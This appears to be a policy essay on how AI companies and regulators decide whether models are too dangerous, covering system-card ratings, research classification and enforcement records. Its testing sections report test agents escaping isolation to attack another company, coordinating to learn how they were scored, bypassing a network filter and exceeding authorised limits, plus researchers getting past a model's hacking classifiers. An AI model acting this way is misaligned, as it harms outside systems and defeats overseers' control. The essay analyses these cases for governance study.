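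An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked how much of a problem it is to define AGI, since ordinary law is full of vague terms. Hernandez answers that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing the limits. But AI companies would probably face only fines, and they might treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while avoiding 80% of what lawmakers intended.

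The claim about timing is too strong. Lawmakers can ban something for what it is likely to do, and the EU's AI Act already bans manipulative AI that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But someone then has to estimate that likelihood, and written categories were supposed to spare reviewers that task.

The argument about vagueness is stronger, and it contradicts the 2022 reply, whose author hoped that vague wording would slow AI down. Vague wording helps a company if it may go ahead until somebody proves a violation. The radiation rule ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") burdened the nuclear industry, but a reactor needs a licence before it can operate.

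Hernandez prefers the approach of nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, the equivalent might be a ban on models that can, for example, copy themselves without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. The developer would be liable as soon as a model had such an ability, whatever anyone intended.

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but the sandbagging experiment and METR's tests showed that deception and ability in AI systems are much harder to measure. Compute is much easier to measure than either. Yet Hernandez thinks compute limits are blunt and that company lawyers would find ways around them.

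### Classifying research

A rule about research has to sort ideas by risk before anyone has used them to build a dangerous model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the United States could make some AI research secret, as it did with nuclear research. Scher works at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is secret by default from the moment anyone produces it, even at a university or a private company. No official has to recognise the danger first. Since 1954, officials have been able to release information if they judge that this poses no undue risk.

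For AI, Congress would have to give an agency the power to decide which forms of research to classify. An episode from nuclear history suggests that this could take a lot of expertise. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. Probably the most important one reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A compliance officer with a list of forbidden topics might easily have approved a paper about carbon. Likewise, a dull paper on training efficiency might do more to bring about dangerous AI than a paper about weapons.

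US law makes it hard for the government to block a publication in advance, because it must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do, and doubt that a speculative risk from AI would meet the same standard. If they are right, courts would rarely block safe research but could permit very dangerous research because nobody had yet demonstrated the harm.

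According to Mark and Scher, approval of models before release would be easier to defend if the law set clear standards and required prompt decisions that courts could review. But even slightly vague wording might leave the agency unable to block anything, because US courts now require clear authority from Congress for rules of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, they also no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of its own powers.

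Rules could also be out of date before they take effect. White House officials can spend 90 days reviewing a proposal and another 90 reviewing the final version, with 30 to 180 days of public comment in between. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs separate approval, which can take over 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from many of these steps.

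Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI research than for nuclear weapons, because people can share the research from a personal computer and test it without rare materials. Prosecutors also hesitate to bring cases over leaks, since a trial might reveal more secrets. A publication ban would mainly restrict researchers who publish openly, including those who work on safety, and would do little to stop a company that already keeps its methods secret from using its own discoveries.

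## What AI companies' own reviewers have decided

The EU's and California's compute thresholds do not stop a company from releasing a model, so the company that built a frontier model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. Since 2025 the largest developers have published a good deal about these decisions, mostly in system cards, which report a model's test results and safeguards.

### Who decides

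Legal and compliance staff at a frontier developer work out what the law requires and make sure the company does it. They seldom judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Safety teams do that by running capability evaluations. They then recommend what to do about the results, and executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and company leaders can reject its advice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy left the decision to the chief executive and one other senior official.

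Vaniver's objection to compliance departments therefore mostly doesn't apply to these companies, because the people who assess their models know a great deal about AI. A separate problem is that the executives who can overrule these assessors are also responsible for revenue.

The objection fits ordinary companies better. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed 671 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 for Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Companies typically put half of their AI governance staff in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Asked what made the work difficult, 49% of respondents chose a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, and 61% said they had no tangible measures to report. Most teams were small, and only ten respondents expected to need no more staff in the next year. The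 IAPP sells an AI governance qualification, and Credo AI, its partner on the report, sells AI governance software, so both benefit if companies feel unprepared.

Things may not have improved since. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Of those surveyed, 47% considered their technical roles understaffed, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. Privacy staff are only a rough proxy for AI reviewers, although many companies have given them AI review as extra work. These surveys measured what people thought of their own departments, and none tested whether anyone could recognise a dangerous system.

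### Releasing what they could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required the protections if a model reached a set level of dangerous capability, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was well below that level. Anthropic explained in its full report that Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

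Applying that rule had fairly mild consequences. Anthropic added filters that block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left most other uses alone. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One of these limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes the weights harder to steal because the file is so large. Anthropic admitted that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model.

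OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's rules rate a model "High" for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company gave ChatGPT agent this rating as a precaution, while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious ones to experts. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without such measures, but he did not discuss withholding it altogether.

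These ratings may have been false alarms. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices, though it was too small to rule one out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains in more detail how reviewers reach such a rating. A model is "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI concluded from past incidents that severe harm required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing this consistently. It had a test related to each skill, but one used hacking puzzles with scripted solutions, another covered only web applications, and the third used simulated networks that nobody was defending. OpenAI therefore considered passing all three tests necessary for a "High" rating, but not proof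 that a model deserved one.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as "High" because the company could not rule out the capability. But a pass mark can put fairly similar models in different categories. On two of the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had placed below "High": they matched on the hacking puzzles, and the newer model scored 90% on web applications, compared with 87% for the older one.

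OpenAI also scores biology results cautiously. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers, so that they don't make the model appear less capable.

The "High" cyber rating again led to a release with safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and pass risky requests to an older model that is worse at hacking. A security researcher who triggers a false alarm therefore gets weaker help instead of none.

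On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High". By 1 September, it had decided that Astra did meet that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

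OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards for everyone else might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action, but in software that calls the model directly, the task would stop.

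Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after finding that it had reached the first of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Reviewers had settled that the model needed special protection. The remaining doubt was about the second threshold, where a false clearance would mean missing a more serious ability.

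### Why safeguards usually win

In most of these cases, reviewers who could not rule out a danger released the model with safeguards. This outcome differs from both the paralysis hoped for in the 2022 reply and the blind approval that the reply attributed to Vaniver. The blocking rule described earlier helps explain it, once reviewers can choose to release a model with safeguards as well as to approve or block it.

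Suppose safeguards prevent a share *r* of the harm that a dangerous model would do, and cost *c* in expense and harmless requests refused. Releasing the model with safeguards then has an expected cost of

*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*.

As before, let *L* be 100 and *B* be 1, and suppose that *c* is 0.05 and the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss is 5 from releasing it without safeguards and 0.95 from blocking it. If the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the expected loss from releasing it with them is only 0.55, so a reviewer who would otherwise have blocked the model can sensibly release it. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the expected loss is 2.55 and the reviewer should block it. Blocking the model and releasing it with safeguards are equally good when the safeguards prevent 82% of the harm.

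So a lot depends on *r*, which the company estimates itself. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. This is a large improvement, but the safeguards may prevent less than 91.5% of the harm, because the most capable attackers are likely to be the most persistent. On the other hand, a company can ban users and fix weaknesses as it finds them.

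### Danger during testing

The clearest false clearances of 2026 happened before anyone had decided whether to release a model. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and believed it had isolated them. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

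METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The incidents dated back to April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

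The companies knew that these models might be able to break into computers, since they were testing for that ability, but they overestimated the barriers around the tests. A better way to tell dangerous models from safe ones would have helped little, and a regulator who approved only releases would have reviewed the models too late. The incidents are also weak evidence of how often companies make this mistake, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without trouble.

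### When companies held back

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a new version of the policy removed this promise, and that Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that one company's pause prevents less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, which makes *L* smaller in the blocking rule. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. As with the NRC's radiation rule, strictness changed although nobody had discovered that the danger was smaller.

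Companies did stop some work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned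 for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

These exceptions mostly concern models or agents acting outside their instructions, while the precautionary ratings concern people misusing a model. A company can filter user requests to limit misuse, but filters do much less to stop an agent from exceeding its authority during an ordinary task. Reviewers may therefore have held back because they had no safeguard they trusted.

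The pauses could also have a less flattering explanation. They followed a public embarrassment, which fits the theory that reviewers become cautious when people can see the harm and know whom to blame. Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra also probably cost OpenAI less than delaying its predecessor would have, because customers already had a similar model. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

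### How far to trust the companies' own accounts

System cards have the same selection problem as the records of older regulators. Developers normally publish one when they release a model, so the cards will make it look as if companies release models when in doubt. The public learned from a newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. If companies quietly abandoned other models, their reviewers were stricter than the published decisions suggest.

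Outsiders can check some claims by questioning the released model, but they can't inspect the company's internal security. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's evaluations and safeguards, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its "High" security controls in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to define its next safety level before releasing a model that needed the level below, but released Claude Opus 4 without doing so. Anthropic still said it had ruled out the need for more advanced protections.

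A cautious rating can also be good publicity, because saying a model is too capable to release without special protection advertises the model. The ratings are better evidence that companies are willing to add safeguards than that they are willing to lose money. Admissions that hurt a company, such as Anthropic's disclosure of the breaches, deserve more trust, although OpenAI's admission came after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

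A published assessment can also fall behind the product. OpenAI (2026) added updated alignment tests to the Astra system card on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for logging these changes, but customers were already using the model when it made them.

Even completely honest system cards would be better evidence of how strict a company's reviewers are than of how well they tell dangerous models from safe ones. Measuring the latter would require finding out which models were dangerous, and a company that adds safeguards as soon as it has doubts about a model may never learn whether the model needed them.

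### Could AI do the reviewing?

Understaffed compliance departments have reason to automate. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), produced with the compliance software company konaAI, covered 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% said they used AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong framework for governing AI.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI agents to do much more of the compliance work, including testing models, filing reports, tracking changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. Some tasks would remain slow or expensive. An agent cannot guard a data centre, replace human testers where a law requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

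Their argument is mainly about cost, and much of the work they describe involves no judgement about danger. Cheaper testing could still indirectly help reviewers tell dangerous AI from safe AI, because they could run far more tests and small companies could afford some for the first time. The sabotage experiment at Anthropic is encouraging because a human expert found the decisive evidence in conversations that an AI agent had produced. The agent helped by giving a skilled reviewer more to examine, so a company that replaced the reviewer with the agent would have lost that benefit.

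Companies might also learn to satisfy the tool without making their models safer. When Rozenshtein raised this worry in his podcast discussion with colleagues, Frazier answered that companies would have little reason to game automated compliance because it would not reward them for changing their behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using approved tools might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have obeyed the law. They do, however, propose denying these benefits to companies that mislead or manipulate the tool.

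The most demanding part of their proposal is the "automatability trigger", which delays a law until AI can cheaply do the compliance work. Their example is a law requiring permission to export the weights of certain expensive models. It would cover a model that makes someone without advanced training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so. The law would take effect only after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify these models for no more than $10,000 each, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1%.

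Such a tool would need to sort dangerous models from safe ones much better than any examiner did in the experiments described earlier. If 5 of 100 models were dangerous, it would catch almost all of the dangerous ones, and only about 16% of the models it flagged would be safe. If only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, about 91% of the flagged models would be safe.

It would also be difficult to prove that a tool was this good. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch all of them. Someone would first have to establish what those models could do. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices did not settle that question for even one set of models, since the chance that they met the 50% standard is roughly 40%.

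The 1% and 50% figures are only illustrations, and lawmakers could choose easier ones. But the law would restrict nobody until the Secretary was satisfied. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools to detect them, in which case the trigger would delay the law until after companies needed it.

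## How AI regulators have enforced their rules

Some governments have regulated AI without a tool that reliably identifies dangerous systems. New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since 2023, and the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 medical devices that contain AI. Italy's data-protection authority once blocked ChatGPT, and the European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

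AI regulators' enforcement records show how officials treat real companies, although, as with older regulators, false clearances are easier to find than false alarms.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain software to choose between job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (*DCWP AEDT FAQ*). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give the required notices.

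The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's, here 0.8, is called the impact ratio. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. If the software passed only 10 of the women, the employer would still comply by publishing the result, although it might lose a lawsuit under another law. City officials therefore only have to judge whether an employer has done the audit properly, which is easier than judging whether the software is harmful.

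For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The results were only slightly better among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

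The study cannot show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such software, and others may have emailed their notices or put their audits where the students did not find them. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies if they rely on the software's score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight is not covered, but would be if it gave the score slightly more weight.

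Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders could not check whether this was true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

The published audits probably also overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Not publishing may be cheaper, because a violation that continued all year could cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

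Even the published figures can mislead, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose another 20 women in the example above had applied without stating their sex, and the software had rejected them all. The published ratio would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

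At least one employer told the researchers that it had instead stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City, though it used such software elsewhere. If the software was fair, this was a false alarm, and it came to light only because the researchers happened to survey the company.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, could see records that the students could not. A December 2025 audit by the Comptroller's office covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved issues such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them and whether companies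 had posted the results properly.

This comparison is better evidence about reviewers than the students' search, because two groups of reviewers examined the same cases. If the state auditors were right, the city missed at least 16 of the 17 violations. But the auditors called the violations only potential, and one company could have several, so the figures do not show how many of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies also came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample left out the employers most likely to be ignoring the law.

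The ethics boards that reviewed the low-risk study of veterans' clinics were mostly too strict, while the city's officials were too lenient. Fear of complaints may partly explain the difference. The city mainly waited for job applicants to complain, but few applicants could know that software had rejected them, let alone that its audit was defective. Those who did complain might not have got through. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's telephone line, 75% never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

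### Medical devices that contain AI

Nearly all AI medical devices reach US hospitals through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer chooses a device already on the market and shows the FDA that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. This does not require a new trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the earlier device may have been cleared the same way, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. A new kind of device can instead take the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

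Under 510(k), a reviewer mainly checks whether two devices are alike. The reviewer can get this right and still clear a device that nobody has shown to help patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% counts a device again each time it was recalled. Counting each device once, about 3.4% of the 950 were recalled within a year of clearance.

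Lee and colleagues also checked whether manufacturers had reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, period of clearance and type of manufacturer. Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also sell more units, which would give more people the chance to notice a fault.

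A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. It covered 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. But other differences between devices also matter, such as whether they include hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were purely software.

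After allowing for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. The 95% intervals, about 1% to 13% and about 2% to 17%, largely overlap. Their statistical method shrinks weak effects towards zero, which may explain some of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues.

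Recalls are an imperfect measure of how often the FDA clears devices it shouldn't. A recall can be a software correction to a device that doctors are right to keep using, and a useless device may never be recalled because nobody tests it again. The two studies give some reason to think that the FDA clears AI devices on too little evidence. But neither study covers devices that the FDA rejected or that companies never submitted, so they cannot show that this is more common than blocking good devices.

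### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and had no check to keep young children from using it. In April the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to change. OpenAI published more information, gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT was back in Italy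 on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

None of these objections concerned weapons, hacking or a loss of control over AI. They would have applied equally to a much weaker chatbot that handled data in the same way, and better privacy notices could have kept a far more dangerous one online. The Garante acted quickly and before it had finished investigating, as one would have expected from the 2022 reply. But OpenAI got the block lifted without making its model any less capable, so a regulator of this kind would do little to slow AI down.

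The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the main grounds were training on personal data without a legal basis and failing to inform users. OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

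The court considered only whether the Garante was the right authority to impose the fine. Under the EU's privacy law, a company established in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is based. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Garante should therefore have passed the case to Ireland, where the original allegations may still be pursued. Three years after the block, no court had decided whether the Garante's objections were sound.

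### The EU's new powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act does not make these developers wait for approval, but Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can test a model before release and restrict access to it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

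These are considerable powers for a small office. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that it was recruiting 38 more people when enforcement began. By October it had about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP was nowhere near enough. But there are also few frontier developers. The participant in the 2022 discussion who thought an office could watch 20 firms closely might have found 125 people adequate if most of them were technical experts working on those firms.

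The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. One set asked about safety, security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other set went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received the safety questions, and about 20 firms received the questions on copyright and training data. She also said that models were becoming harder to evaluate and that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on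 how outside testing should work.

An official can see that a company has not published a summary of its training data without understanding AI. It is much harder to judge whether the company's answers to safety questions are good enough, and if they are not, the office may have to test the model itself.

Information requests come before any formal proceedings. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* mentioned more than 30 requests but no fine, order or ban on a model. In December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still described the requests as a sign that active enforcement was beginning.

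The lack of a decision by then is not much evidence that the office is lenient, since the Garante took 19 months to go from blocking ChatGPT to issuing a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

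Officials may also be unsure how far their powers extend. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the Act does not cover research, testing or development, which would exclude the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission replies that it can act during testing if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Even on this reading, the Commission seems able to act only after something has gone wrong.

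### What US states can stop

Recent state laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure. California's 2025 law, which has the threshold of 10^26 operations, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a model before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety policies and incident reports.

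In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits, and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Texas goes further than California in one respect. Its law, in force since January 2026, bans AI developed or used with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation. But because the ban depends on the developer's intent, a company that sincerely believed its dangerous model was safe would not violate it. The sceptic of an AGI ban noticed the same gap in existing laws in 2022.

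### Leniency, staff or legal power

In these records, officials more often failed to act against a possible violation than stopped something harmless. Part of that difference arises because missed violations are easier to find. The rest could have several causes, such as too few staff, a lack of power to act, or a failure to use existing powers, and each calls for a different remedy.

New York City's officials blamed a lack of resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. They may also have lacked the power to investigate on their own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not give the city this power, but Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the state's audit found the city had it and rarely used it. Their firm, DCI, advises employers on the bias audits the law requires and would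 gain from stricter enforcement.

The city's response to the audit suggests that a lack of resources and power does not fully explain its enforcement record. Officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and neither step would have taken many resources. They accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found, saying only that they might look into some of them. Officials did not need skill at spotting violations to pursue these cases, because the auditors had already identified them. The department may have good reasons to put the many other laws it enforces first, but the effect on employers is the same as if it were lenient.

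Much of the leniency toward medical devices comes from the law. The FDA can refuse clearance and sometimes asks for clinical data, but Congress made similarity to an earlier device the main test. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence. A reviewer who was unsure about a device could then permit it temporarily, instead of having to either block it or clear it indefinitely.

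The European Commission has the legal power to restrict a model, but it faces pressure from abroad. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Officials who expect that reaction to a fine might well hesitate to take an American model off the market, even if they understood the model well.

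The Commission also depends on access that another government can cut off. It had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government issued export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Those orders came from outside AI regulation, but in June 2026 they took a frontier model away from its users because of its capabilities, which none of the regulators described here had done.

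## The eighteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 export-control order is the closest real test of the 2022 disagreement, because US officials had to decide within days whether a frontier model was too dangerous to stay publicly available. They blocked it, as one would have expected from the 2022 reply, and reversed the decision less than three weeks later.

### From release to return

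On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, about AI models that are good at hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review scheme. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier version proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House had postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but under the final text, nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

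A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attack.

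Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for requests about hacking and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, and that it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore have obtained only harmless material.

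Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico story relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

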